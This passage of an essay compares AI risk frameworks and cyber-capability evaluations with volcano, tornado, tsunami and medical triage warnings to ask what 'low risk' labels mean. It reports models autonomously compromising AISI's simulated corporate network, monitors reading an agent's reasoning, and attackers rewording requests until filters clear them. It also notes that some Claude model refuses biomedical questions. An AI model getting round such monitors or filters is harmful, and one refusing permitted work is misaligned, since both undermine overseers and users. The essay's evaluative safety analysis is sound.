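Developers have to decide what to call a model that passes these tests, and OpenAI has changed the label it uses. Its 2023 framework rated each kind of risk on four levels. The levels for cybersecurity were as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Help with tasks other than programming, such as translation, but not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack | Deploy it |
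| Medium | Make attackers substantially more productive, for example by halving the time that key tasks take | Deploy it |
| High | Find valuable weaknesses in well-defended targets without human help, or carry out an attack from a detailed plan | Develop it further, but not deploy it |
| Critical | Find and exploit weaknesses of every severity in any software, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Neither deploy it nor develop it further |

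The permissions depended on a model's rating after OpenAI added safeguards, so OpenAI could still release a model that started at "high" if safeguards brought it down to "medium". OpenAI said "low" generally meant that the risk was "not yet a significant problem".

The April 2025 version kept only the High and Critical levels and applied them to what a model can do before safeguards are added. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI explained in the change log that it dropped "low" and "medium" because those levels played no operational part in its work. The table supports this, since both levels had the same consequence. A guard model's "controversial" label is similarly redundant in software that can only allow or block.

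In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the revision, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the full scale of the old framework had been helpful for comparing models. On a numerical version, where 1 is low and 4 is critical, Mowshowitz had put GPT-4 Turbo at about 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.7 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The old levels also led readers to ask how dangerous "medium" was and what might change that. Mowshowitz concedes that the two lower levels could look useless, since every OpenAI model would be at least "low" and everyone had agreed that "medium" models could be released.

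A risk level that changes no decision today can still give people time to prepare for the next one. In 2023, OpenAI could rate a model "low" for cybersecurity only if it found that the model couldn't meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. The 2025 revision removed that definition. A model is now below High simply because nobody has concluded that it is High, so the category includes models just under the threshold along with those nowhere near it. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, which a model reaches before a critical level, partly preserve the distinction between the two.

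OpenAI no longer gives models a label as reassuring as "low risk". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a more favourable review, describes the new version as clearer about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. The review still expresses doubt that the framework is much of a commitment, because its sections on safeguards don't set a level of assurance.

A rating below High also rules out less than "low risk" would suggest. The framework concerns severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could make fraud much easier without coming near that threshold. The 2025 version also dropped persuasion, one of the original four categories, so a model with no High rating may never have been tested for it. OpenAI's reason was that persuasion didn't meet the new criteria,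 one of which is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Mowshowitz replied that people might be unable to stop a sufficiently persuasive system once it had persuaded them not to.

OpenAI still used the two levels in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, described the framework's cybersecurity ratings as High or Critical.

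### When a developer can't rule a capability out

A test can show that a model has a capability, give good grounds for thinking that the model lacks it, or do neither. A system with only the labels "reached" and "not reached" has to put inconclusive results under one of them. A developer who acts only on proof of danger treats an inconclusive result as an all-clear, much like software that records an unfinished file scan as "clean" instead of "not analysed".

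When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter safety standard without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. The standard made the model's weights (the numbers that define it) harder to steal and added filters against weapons help. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time without that standard because it considered the danger ruled out for that model.

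Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) sorts models into three zones. Green allows routine deployment with continuous monitoring, so it is not a full all-clear. Yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means suspending development or deployment. The laboratory placed none of the models it tested in the red zone, and all of them were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. Most were yellow for persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in yellow. Reporting that uncertainty is more informative than forcing a choice between green and yellow, but it leaves open which safeguards a developer should use in the meantime.

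OpenAI used the same wording about a new model, Astra, in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, the company concluded it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. The monitors read the model's reasoning and could prompt a security team to interrupt risky activity.

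Those precautions began before OpenAI had proof, and later results supported them. By November, OpenAI had rated the successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Critical, and test results that AISI published in December supported that rating for both models. One case can't show how often such suspicions are right, though, and developers have less reason to revisit wrong ones. Unnecessary safeguards also have drawbacks, such as Claude Fable 5's refusals of biomedical questions.

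The standard also depends on what a developer counts as ruling a capability out. No finite number of failed attempts brings the upper bound on a model's success rate to zero, so a developer that took "ruling out" literally would have to apply the strictest safeguards to every model. If the developer decides how much doubt is acceptable after the test, it can use the standard to justify either outcome. Outsiders can check the decision only if they know in advance which tests, how many attempts and what result would be enough.

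### How quickly a negative result expires

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated network for a model to attack. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted weak routes into its earlier ranges but not into this one, so the models had to find their own. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps.

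| Model | Result | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempt succeeded | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs succeeded | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs succeeded | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI released Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference between their results. The calculation that gives an upper bound on the success rate when every attempt fails also gives a lower bound when every attempt succeeds, which is 0.05^(1/n) for n attempts. The lower bound is 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which had 12 attempts, and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its upper bound would be 22%. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

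Sol's failure in AISI's tests was a poor guide to what the next model could do, and it may not even settle what Sol could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The successful runs show how much a time limit can matter. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solve took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have failed all 12, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 22% on the success rate of a model that succeeds nearly every time. A 24-hour limit would have cut off at least six of GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes.

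A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it gave them no login credentials. This makes the Astra results less informative about an attacker who starts outside the network, and Sol's failure slightly more convincing, since Sol had the extra access too. The range had no security team watching it, no cloud systems and no real users, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a defended company unnoticed. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' capabilities.

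Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes another set of tests, run on real software and hardware and divided into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite challenges. Astra solved 39% of the Hard challenges, compared with Sol's 17%, but neither model solved an Elite one. These results don't conflict with those from AISI's range, which involves different skills. The difficulty levels are a weak guide to what models find difficult. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones (17% and 14%), and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium (39% and 30%). The Elite result therefore gives little idea of how far either model is from solving an Elite challenge, and a reader who saw only that result could be too quick to conclude that the most serious attacks were still out of reach.

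Other negative results in this field have quickly become outdated. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, but Mythos Preview later succeeded at 73% of them. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview solved "Cooling Tower", a cyber range no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version had the same name as the earlier one, so evaluators need to state exactly which version they tested.

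OpenAI's own assessments changed almost as fast. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. By June 2025, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It classified Sol as High for cybersecurity by the summer of 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical that November.

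AISI cites an estimate that the length of software tasks models can handle has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If dangerous tasks follow the same trend, a model that can handle only tasks half as long as an attack requires has a safety margin of about four months, and one that can handle only a quarter of the length has a little over eight. Those figures describe progress across successive models, but a model already in use can also improve when someone writes better software around it. In 2023, OpenAI planned to repeat its tests as often as needed to catch any substantial change, including whenever effective computing power more than doubled. Its 2025 framework relies on less demanding automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases, and uses occasional deeper studies to check them. Tests that take less work are more likely to be repeated on time, but also more likely to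 miss an ability that needs careful elicitation.

People who have never run a capability test also rely on negative results. A company may have accepted a weakness in its network years ago because few attackers had the skill to exploit it. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. The centre also warned against taking the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It expects models that anyone can download to reach comparable ability during 2027. A developer can't impose safeguards on someone running such a model on their own computer, so a company that waits for evidence of attacks may have only months to fix weaknesses it had classed as low risk.

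## What did volcano and weather warnings teach about the lowest level?

On 27 September 2014, Mount Ontake in central Japan erupted while its alert level was 1, the lowest of five. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) sets these levels, and its keyword for level 1 was "normal". The eruption killed 58 people and left five missing, and Jiji Press' *Victims of Mt. Ontake Eruption Remembered 11 Years On* (2025) describes it as Japan's worst volcanic disaster since the Second World War. JMA had been watching the volcano closely for more than two weeks and had decided several times to keep the level at 1.

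### Seventeen days at level 1

The official definition of level 1 was less reassuring than its keyword suggested. The Coordinating Committee for Prediction of Volcanic Eruptions' *火山情報の提供に関する報告* (2015), an expert report on how JMA had informed the public, gives the definition as calm activity overall but danger inside the crater. Level 2 restricts access to the area around the crater, and level 3 closes the mountain. JMA's criteria for Ontake listed several signs that pointed to level 2, including 50 or more volcanic earthquakes in a day.

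The committee's report and the later appeal judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, give this sequence of events:

| Date in September 2014 | What the instruments recorded | What JMA did |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52 earthquakes, too small to feel | Kept level 1 |
| 11 | 85 earthquakes | Kept level 1 and issued a bulletin about the increase |
| 12 to 24 | Roughly 10 to 30 earthquakes a day, and five of a low-frequency type that can precede eruptions | Kept level 1 and issued two more bulletins |
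| 25 | Distances between stations around the mountain had grown by under a centimetre | Discussed whether the mountain was swelling, and kept level 1 |
| 27, 11:41 | Continuous tremor, followed at 11:45 by tilting of the ground | Began to prepare an announcement |
| 27, 11:52 | Eruption | Reported it at 12:00 and raised the level to 3 at 12:36 |

Staff at the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) compared these signs with earlier eruptions. Before a very small eruption in 2007, they had counted 164 earthquakes in one day. JMA's *御嶽山の火山活動（2014年５月～2014年10月13日）* adds that there was also tremor before that eruption, and the mountain swelled measurably. In 2014 there was no tremor until eleven minutes before the eruption. The comparison was reasonable, but it rested on very few eruptions, and the one in 2014 didn't follow the pattern. Toshitsugu Fujii, who headed JMA's expert panel, said that large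 eruptions give clear signs but "it is very difficult to predict eruptions of this smaller scale", as *Ontake Erupts, Shows Difficulty of Predicting Volcanic Disaster* reported two days after the 2014 eruption.

In the first bulletin, JMA said that ash might come out in and near the crater that had erupted in 2007, and asked people to stay on guard. Anyone who read this had better information than the word "normal" gave them, but the committee found that the bulletins had not necessarily reached climbers. JMA had sent them to local authorities without urging anyone to tell the mountain huts, and because the bulletins weren't warnings, they didn't trigger any of the authorities' prepared responses.

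An outside check also failed. On 11 September, JMA and volcanologists at Nagoya University agreed by email that low-frequency earthquakes or tremor would mean the activity had advanced. Low-frequency earthquakes began three days later. On 17 September, JMA wrote that it didn't plan to raise the level unless something else changed, and the volcanologists did not object. One of them later testified that the message had felt wrong but that he hadn't known enough to argue against it. The appeal court treated the lack of objection as a sign that experts at the time would not generally have predicted the eruption. It is weak evidence of that, because volcanologists who couldn't tell whether the volcano would erupt would also have had no grounds to object.

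Seismometers at the summit and one other station were also broken when the volcano erupted, and the "Normal" label did not indicate this. Nagano Prefecture had installed the seismometers, and their data fed into JMA's monitoring.

### The lawsuits over the unraised level

The Japan Times (2017) reported that relatives of five victims sued for ¥140 million in January 2017 because JMA had not raised the level to 2. The case grew to 32 plaintiffs, who sought ¥376 million from the national and prefectural governments. According to Jiji Press' *Tokyo High Court Rejects Claim over Mt. Ontake Deaths*, the trial court found in July 2022 that officials had breached their duty of care by keeping level 1 without properly considering data that may have hinted at an eruption. It still dismissed the claim because it thought local authorities could not have closed the area in time even if JMA had raised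 the level. In October 2024, the Tokyo High Court upheld the dismissal and overturned the finding of a breach.

The plaintiffs argued that 50 earthquakes in a day required JMA to raise the alert to level 2 by the morning of 12 September at the latest. That would have left two weeks to keep people away from the crater. The High Court disagreed because a note beside the criteria called them a guide, to be weighed with other data. JMA deleted the note after the eruption, but the court held that this couldn't change what the criteria had meant before. According to the Ministry of Justice's summary of the ruling, *国家賠償請求控訴事件*, JMA's decision was unlawful only if it went beyond the permitted limits and was markedly unreasonable.

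The two sides also disagreed about how to handle uncertainty. On 25 September, JMA's staff couldn't rule out that the mountain was swelling. The plaintiffs said that this alone called for level 2, because the system is meant to prevent disasters. The court answered that a warning requires observations that lead scientists to expect a dangerous event, and that a movement no larger than the noise in the data was not enough. Level 1 was therefore the default until someone had evidence of danger, whereas Anthropic chose the opposite default for Claude Opus 4.

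The High Court cited three earlier years in which Ontake had more than 50 earthquakes in a day. An eruption followed in 2007 but not in 1988 or 1992. Taken at face value, that is a one-in-three chance of an eruption. By the two-label rule, staying at level 1 would then be right only if an eruption with people at the crater was less than twice as bad as a needless closure. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of an eruption runs from about 1% to 91%. Even at the lower end, staying at level 1 is right only if an eruption is less than about 118 times as bad as a needless closure, and many people would consider the loss of 63 lives worse than that.

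This calculation is easier to do in hindsight. The 2007 eruption was very small, so the chance of a deadly eruption was lower than the chance of any eruption, and a closure saves only the people who obey it. The court was also answering a different question. It accepted that JMA should consider how much damage an eruption might do, but held that the number of hikers on the mountain could hardly affect the level, because the warnings exist to protect whoever is there. Under the two-label rule, however, a crowded summit in the climbing season is a good reason to warn earlier.

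The families have continued the case. Particle.news' *Otaki Marks 11 Years Since Mount Ontake Eruption With Memorial* reported that an appeal was pending at the Supreme Court in September 2025.

### From "normal" to a reminder

The expert committee began meeting a month after the eruption. According to minutes published by the Japan Meteorological Agency, one member suspected that ordinary people took "normal" to mean safe. Another found the word odd if people at level 1 might still have to act on a bulletin. A third thought some climbers might have stayed at home if the agency had issued a clearer notice, without the word "normal", on 10 or 11 September.

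The committee recommended "活火山であることに留意", roughly "keep in mind that this is an active volcano". A government working group, which Fujii also chaired, recommended the same phrase, according to Nagano Prefecture's *噴火を契機とした御嶽山の火山防災対策*. Some committee members objected that the existing keywords were too well established to change. One member doubted that the same words could suit both Ontake and Mount Fuji and preferred to have no keyword. Another suggestion was "danger inside the crater".

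That last suggestion seems the best because it identifies where the danger is. The chosen phrase has the advantage of not guaranteeing anything, but it is true of every active volcano in Japan on every day of the year, so it gives a climber no information about today.

JMA made the change at 2 p.m. on 18 May 2015. Its software was not ready, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *御嶽山の噴火災害を踏まえた火山情報の見直しについて* (2015), so messages still contained the word "normal" until about autumn, and JMA added a note to ask readers to mentally replace it with the new phrase. JMA also began to mark special bulletins as special, and planned a rapid alert for eruptions that had already started. A committee member warned that people might think they were safe as long as no such alert came.

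The keyword for level 1 changed more than the measures attached to it. An alert-level table from Semboku City uses the new keyword but still describes volcanic activity at level 1 as calm. It lists "nothing in particular" under measures for climbers, apart from closing the crater itself if conditions require it. The Japan Meteorological Agency writes in *噴火警戒レベルの運用とレベル４のキーワード変更について* (2022) that the keywords show at a glance what people should do. Unlike "do not approach the crater", "keep in mind" does not specify any action for climbers.

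It isn't known whether the new words have changed anyone's behaviour. Maruyama, Mitsui and colleagues, in *富士山における登山者の火山噴火に関する認識*, surveyed hikers on Mount Fuji in September 2021 and found that more than 80% were aware that an eruption was possible. But a single survey of awareness, taken six years after the change on Japan's most famous volcano, can't separate the effect of the keyword from that of the Ontake disaster, or of a 2015 law that made climbers responsible for trying to inform themselves. Nagoya University's *アンケート調査に基づいた登山者が求める火山情報と登山者に役立つ火山情報の解明* (2026), a report on a climber survey project, says that researchers still don't know enough about how well the public understands volcanic information. It also mentions Kusatsu-Shirane, which was also at level 1, under the new wording, when it erupted in 2018 and caught skiers before anyone had recognised the danger.

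JMA's changes to the criteria and the restrictions probably matter more than the keyword. The agency now publishes its criteria for raising or lowering the level, in documents such as *御嶽山の噴火警戒レベル判定基準* (2025). When it returned Ontake to level 1 in August 2017, local authorities kept their ban on climbing above the ninth station, and an official told The Japan Times that activity had not fallen back to what it was before the eruption. Level 1 was therefore no longer an all-clear there, regardless of the keyword. 加藤, 堀 and colleagues report in *御嶽山火山噴火緊急減災対策砂防計画に関する行政機関アンケートからみた現状と課題* that JMA raised Ontake to level 2 in February 2022, after more earthquakes and a rise in the ground on the south side, and lowered it again in June. No eruption followed. Several committee members had asked JMA to respond this way, raising the level to 2 quickly and lowering it quickly if nothing happened, and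 one had told it not to be afraid of false alarms.

### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

Ontake's climbers lacked a reason to take a precaution, but in the Italian city of L'Aquila, an official's reassurance led some people to give up one they had already been taking.

Italy's commission on major risks met in L'Aquila on 31 March 2009, after months of small earthquakes there. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the national civil protection department, said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was no danger because the small earthquakes were releasing energy. That isn't sound seismology, and the scientists at the meeting were more careful. They judged a large earthquake unlikely but didn't rule it out. Early on 6 April, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

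Many families in L'Aquila usually spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor. Two tremors came late that evening, and relatives of some victims testified that their families had stayed in bed because of what the officials had said. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The court linked 29 of the deaths to the reassurance. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions a year later.

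Nobody can be sure what those families would have done without the interview, and most of the 309 would presumably have died anyway. But "no danger" gave people a reason to drop the habit, which "unlikely but not excluded" would not have done. The experts' cautious judgement reached the public without its qualification, much as a guard model's score is lost when software stores only true or false.

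### Who may declare a tsunami over?

Officials can also end a warning too early. In February 2010, the Chilean navy's oceanographic service cancelled its tsunami warning within an hour and a half of a magnitude 8.8 earthquake. Large waves reached parts of the coast afterward.

In the United States, cancelling a tsunami warning and telling people they can go home are separate decisions. The National Weather Service's two tsunami warning centres issue warnings and cancel them when, based on sea measurements, they no longer expect damaging waves. Only local emergency officials may give the all-clear, because they know whether roads are passable, buildings are sound and gas is leaking. The centres therefore tell people in their messages to wait for those officials.

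This separates a finding about the hazard from permission to act on it, which an AI filter's "safe" label combines. Japan divides the work similarly, with JMA setting the level and local governments closing the mountain. But the division doesn't help if local governments wait for JMA. Municipalities could have restricted access to Ontake at level 1, according to the committee's minutes, but they had no warning from JMA to prompt them.

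### What "marginal" and "slight" mean on a storm map

The US Storm Prediction Center, also part of the National Weather Service, publishes maps of where severe thunderstorms may occur. Until October 2014, the lowest severe category on these maps was "see text", which referred readers to a technical discussion that few would have opened. The centre replaced it with "marginal". It also split the "slight" category, which had covered too wide a range, and named the upper part "enhanced".

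| Category before October 2014 | Category since | Chance of a tornado within 25 miles of a point that is enough for it |
|---|---|---|
| General thunderstorms | General thunderstorms | Under 2% |
| See text | Marginal | 2% |
| Slight | Slight | 5% |
| Upper part of slight | Enhanced | 10% |
| Moderate | Moderate | 30%, or 15% if strong tornadoes are likely enough |
| High | High | 45%, or 30% if strong tornadoes are likely enough |

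(Hail and damaging wind have thresholds of their own and can also put an area into one of these categories.)

Whether 5% is slight depends on the reader. A circle with a radius of 25 miles covers nearly 2,000 square miles. If there is a 5% chance of a tornado in that circle, and the tornado would damage one square mile, a given house has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of being hit, and "slight" if anything overstates the risk. For a county official who has to staff an emergency room, a 1-in-20 chance of a tornado somewhere nearby is serious, and far higher than on an ordinary day. Most people will read the category as their own risk, although it describes the risk to an area.

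The words are also hard to put in order. *Colorful Language* (Ernst and colleagues, 2021) asked a representative sample of American adults to rank the centre's words and colours from least to most risk. People put the colours in roughly the intended order but swapped several of the words. This is unsurprising, because ordinary English doesn't rank "marginal" below "slight" or "moderate" above "enhanced". Respondents who were better with numbers made fewer mistakes. The study tested only how people rank the words and colours, and someone who gets the order wrong may still take shelter when a warning comes.

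Even so, the 2014 revision improved the bottom of the scale in one respect. Readers could take "see text" to mean there was no risk, while "marginal" at least indicates some. The centre could add it because people don't go to a shelter on the basis of a map category alone. Tornado warnings are meant to prompt that, and each covers a small area for a short time.

### Do false alarms make people ignore warnings?

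The obvious way to avoid another disaster like Ontake is to raise the alert above the lowest level sooner. The usual objection is that people stop listening after too many false alarms, but the evidence for this from tornado warnings is mixed.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado follows, was higher, after allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more expected injuries.

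Those effects are large, and they were measured in real casualties, which no laboratory study can do. But the study didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can adjust only for the differences it includes.

*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim and colleagues, 2019) reports four surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether residents said they took shelter. Residents didn't know the ratio and thought warnings were more accurate than they were, so it seems unlikely that the ratio could put them off sheltering. However, people may report acting more prudently in a tornado than they do, so I would not dismiss the casualty figures because of these surveys.

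*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads or risk a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. They had a temperature forecast and a computer aid that recommended when to salt. The experimenters varied the share of false alarms in the aid's advice between groups. Participants made worse decisions when the level of false alarms was very high or very low. A small reduction in false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice or how well they decided.

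Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both. A probability lets people see why a recommendation was sensible even when the night turned out mild. It also informs them when the aid recommends nothing, because they can tell a night with a 15% chance of frost from one with no chance. However, people were playing only for points in a game, and a family with minutes to reach a basement has less time to think about percentages.

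The studies give little support for keeping a volcano at level 1 mainly to protect an agency's credibility. Around three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but by the two-label rule they are still worth giving if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Any loss of trust makes a false alarm worse, and the casualty figures suggest that this loss may be considerable. But it would have to be very large to make a warning not worth giving when the danger kills people. Closing a mountain also depends less on trust than sounding a siren does, because a barrier works even on hikers who doubt the reason for it.

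### Where the comparison with AI fails

A storm's path doesn't depend on which counties forecasters have marked "marginal", so a 5% tornado forecast can stay accurate for years. Attackers, however, reword their requests until a filter clears them, so the filter's measured miss rate may soon be out of date.

Weather forecasters also generally know by the next day whether a tornado touched down, and after a few hundred "slight" days they can check whether 5% was about right. An AI filter gets no such feedback on the items it clears unless someone audits them. Volcano warnings are closer to AI filters in this respect. Ontake erupted only four times between 1979 and 2014, so JMA had almost nothing to test its criteria against, although everyone knew at once when level 1 had been wrong.

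An AI monitor's label also affects the danger itself, unlike a volcano warning. Level 1 influenced how many people stood near the crater, but JMA could not prevent the eruption. An agent's command runs because a monitor approved it, so the operator of an AI system can prevent the harmful event.

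## What has medicine learned from "low risk" categories?

A hospital, like the operator of an AI monitor, can change the outcome it is trying to predict. When a nurse classifies a patient as urgent, a doctor comes sooner and may prevent the harm the nurse feared. Hospitals also see millions of patients, so researchers can count how often patients are wrongly placed in the lower categories.

### Emergency triage and its lowest level

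Emergency departments sort arriving patients so that the sickest don't have to wait. In the United States, 94% of emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), a nurse first asks whether the patient needs lifesaving treatment immediately, then whether the patient is likely to deteriorate, newly confused or in severe pain. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of "resource" the patient will need, such as laboratory tests, scans or intravenous drugs.

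| Level | Who belongs there | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients who need lifesaving treatment immediately | Staff start treatment at once |
| 2 | Patients at high risk, newly confused or in severe pain | Staff find a bed and start treatment quickly |
| 3 | Stable patients who need two or more kinds of resource | They wait behind levels 1 and 2 |
| 4 | Stable patients who need one kind of resource | They wait, sometimes for a separate area for minor cases |
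| 5 | Stable patients who need none | They wait, then have an examination and any prescription they need |

Even level 5 is not an all-clear, because an examination doesn't count as a resource and patients at that level still get one. In one of the handbook's examples, a healthy three-year-old with earache should need only an examination and a prescription. If the nurse's prediction is wrong, whoever examines the child can still discover the mistake.

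Before assigning level 3, 4 or 5, the nurse also checks the patient's vital signs, and a fast pulse or low oxygen is a reason to reconsider. If a patient gets worse in the waiting room, the nurse can change the level and record why. But unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the index sets no maximum wait, so a level 5 patient is guaranteed an examination with no time limit.

When an emergency department is full, colleagues may press the triage nurse to lower a patient's triage level, a practice the Emergency Nurses Association calls dangerous but not uncommon. The level should describe the patient's risk, however busy the department is. Similarly, a monitor may have to clear more items without review when its reviewers are busy, but it should not record a lower risk for those items. If it does, nobody can later tell which ones it would normally have sent for review.

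### How often triage goes wrong

*Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton et al., 2023) compared the levels nurses assigned with the care patients later received, across 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Under-triage means giving a patient too low a priority, as when someone at level 3 turns out to need critical treatment. Over-triage means giving too high a priority, as when someone at level 2 or 3 uses fewer than two kinds of resource. Nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%, so errors on the side of caution were nearly nine times as common.

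The 3.3% is a share of all visits, most of which were not critical, so it is much lower than the miss rate. Nurses placed 34.1% of the patients who needed critical treatment in levels 3 to 5. These included stroke patients at level 4 who needed a clot-dissolving drug and patients at level 3 who were in septic shock. Nurses also placed 16.6% of the other patients in levels 1 and 2. A level of 3 to 5 therefore multiplied the odds of critical illness by 0.341/0.834, or 0.41, which makes it slightly less reassuring than a "safe" label from Llama Guard 3 in Hu's tests.

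Nurses put 61% of visits in level 3, the middle of the scale, and only 0.8% in level 5, the bottom. They put just half of the patients with minor needs in level 4 or 5. A nurse who is unsure can always choose level 3, but putting three-fifths of patients in one level does little to help staff decide whom to see first.

Some groups of patients were also under-triaged more often than others. After adjusting for other differences, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients were 18.5% more likely than White patients to be under-triaged. The increase was 30% for patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, and many of the under-triaged patients needed sugar by injection. A prompt about diabetes drugs at the triage desk might catch some of these cases, but an operator who looked only at the overall miss rate would have no reason to add one.

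The true miss rate could be higher, because the study judged each level by the care that followed and did not examine whether patients later recovered or died. If staff sent a seriously ill level 5 patient home without any tests, the study would count the level as correct. This is similar to verification bias, since a low-risk level can reduce the chance that anyone looks for evidence that it is wrong.

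### A published limit for each kind of error

Ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre or an ordinary hospital. The American College of Surgeons has long published separate targets for the two possible errors. Crews should take no more than about 5% of severely injured patients to an ordinary hospital, but may take up to about 35% of less severely injured patients to a trauma centre.

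Suppose 100 of every 1,000 injured people are severely hurt. A service exactly at both limits would send 5 of them to the wrong hospital and take 315 others to a trauma centre needlessly, which is 63 needless trips for every miss. This ratio doesn't directly estimate how much worse a miss is than a needless trip, because the two-label rule depends on the patients closest to the line. But anyone who thinks 5% is too many, or that 315 needless trips would overwhelm the trauma centre, can dispute a specific number. An AI company could publish the same two limits for each kind of harm its filter covers.

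A miss in trauma care is also easier to correct than many misses by a filter. Doctors at the ordinary hospital examine the patient and can arrange a transfer. This reduces the harm from a miss, though not the ambulance crew's miss rate, so a higher threshold is easier to defend.

### Suicide and the "low risk" patient

In September 2022, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for England's health service, told staff not to sort people who have self-harmed into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment and who can go home. According to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*, NICE wants staff to assess instead what the person needs and how to support their safety, both now and in the longer term. In 2024, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, went further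 and said that organisations could improve safety by no longer asking staff for evidence that they had used tools that sort people this way.

Risk categories had been common for years. NCISH, the UK's national inquiry into suicide by mental health patients, reported that most mental health trusts used tools they had developed themselves. It also reported that most of these tools were meant to predict and categorise suicidal behaviour, despite national guidance against it.

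The inquiry's latest report, *Annual Report 2026* (Appleby, Kapur and colleagues, 2026), covers 18,602 people in the UK and Jersey who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023, within a year of contact with mental health services. In 81% of the cases with an answer recorded, clinicians had judged the immediate risk at the last contact to be low or absent. That share didn't change over the period. *Suicide risk assessment in a large public mental health service* (Wyder, Ray and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in a much smaller Australian series of 68 suicides within 31 days of contact with one service. Most of the 68 people had had a formal risk assessment, and of those, 75% were classified as low risk and none as high risk.

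These figures are miss rates, and the inquiry has no matching figure for patients who lived. If clinicians also judged 81% of those patients to be at low risk, their judgement did not distinguish the two groups, whereas a figure of 97% would mean that it did to some extent.

The 81% may also make clinicians' assessments look less accurate than they were. Patients judged to be at high risk probably received closer care, and the deaths it prevented are missing from the count. Only 46% of the patients who died had seen the service in their last week. For many of the others, the immediate risk may have been low when it was assessed and risen before they died.

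### Why a low-risk group can contain most of the deaths

A label can separate people fairly well and still leave most deaths in the low group, because that group is so large. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 studies. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the patients classified as high risk died by suicide, about six times the rate of 0.9% among the rest.

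Write h for the share of patients labelled high risk and R for how many times greater their risk is. Then

share of deaths in the low-risk group = (1 − h) / (1 − h + hR)

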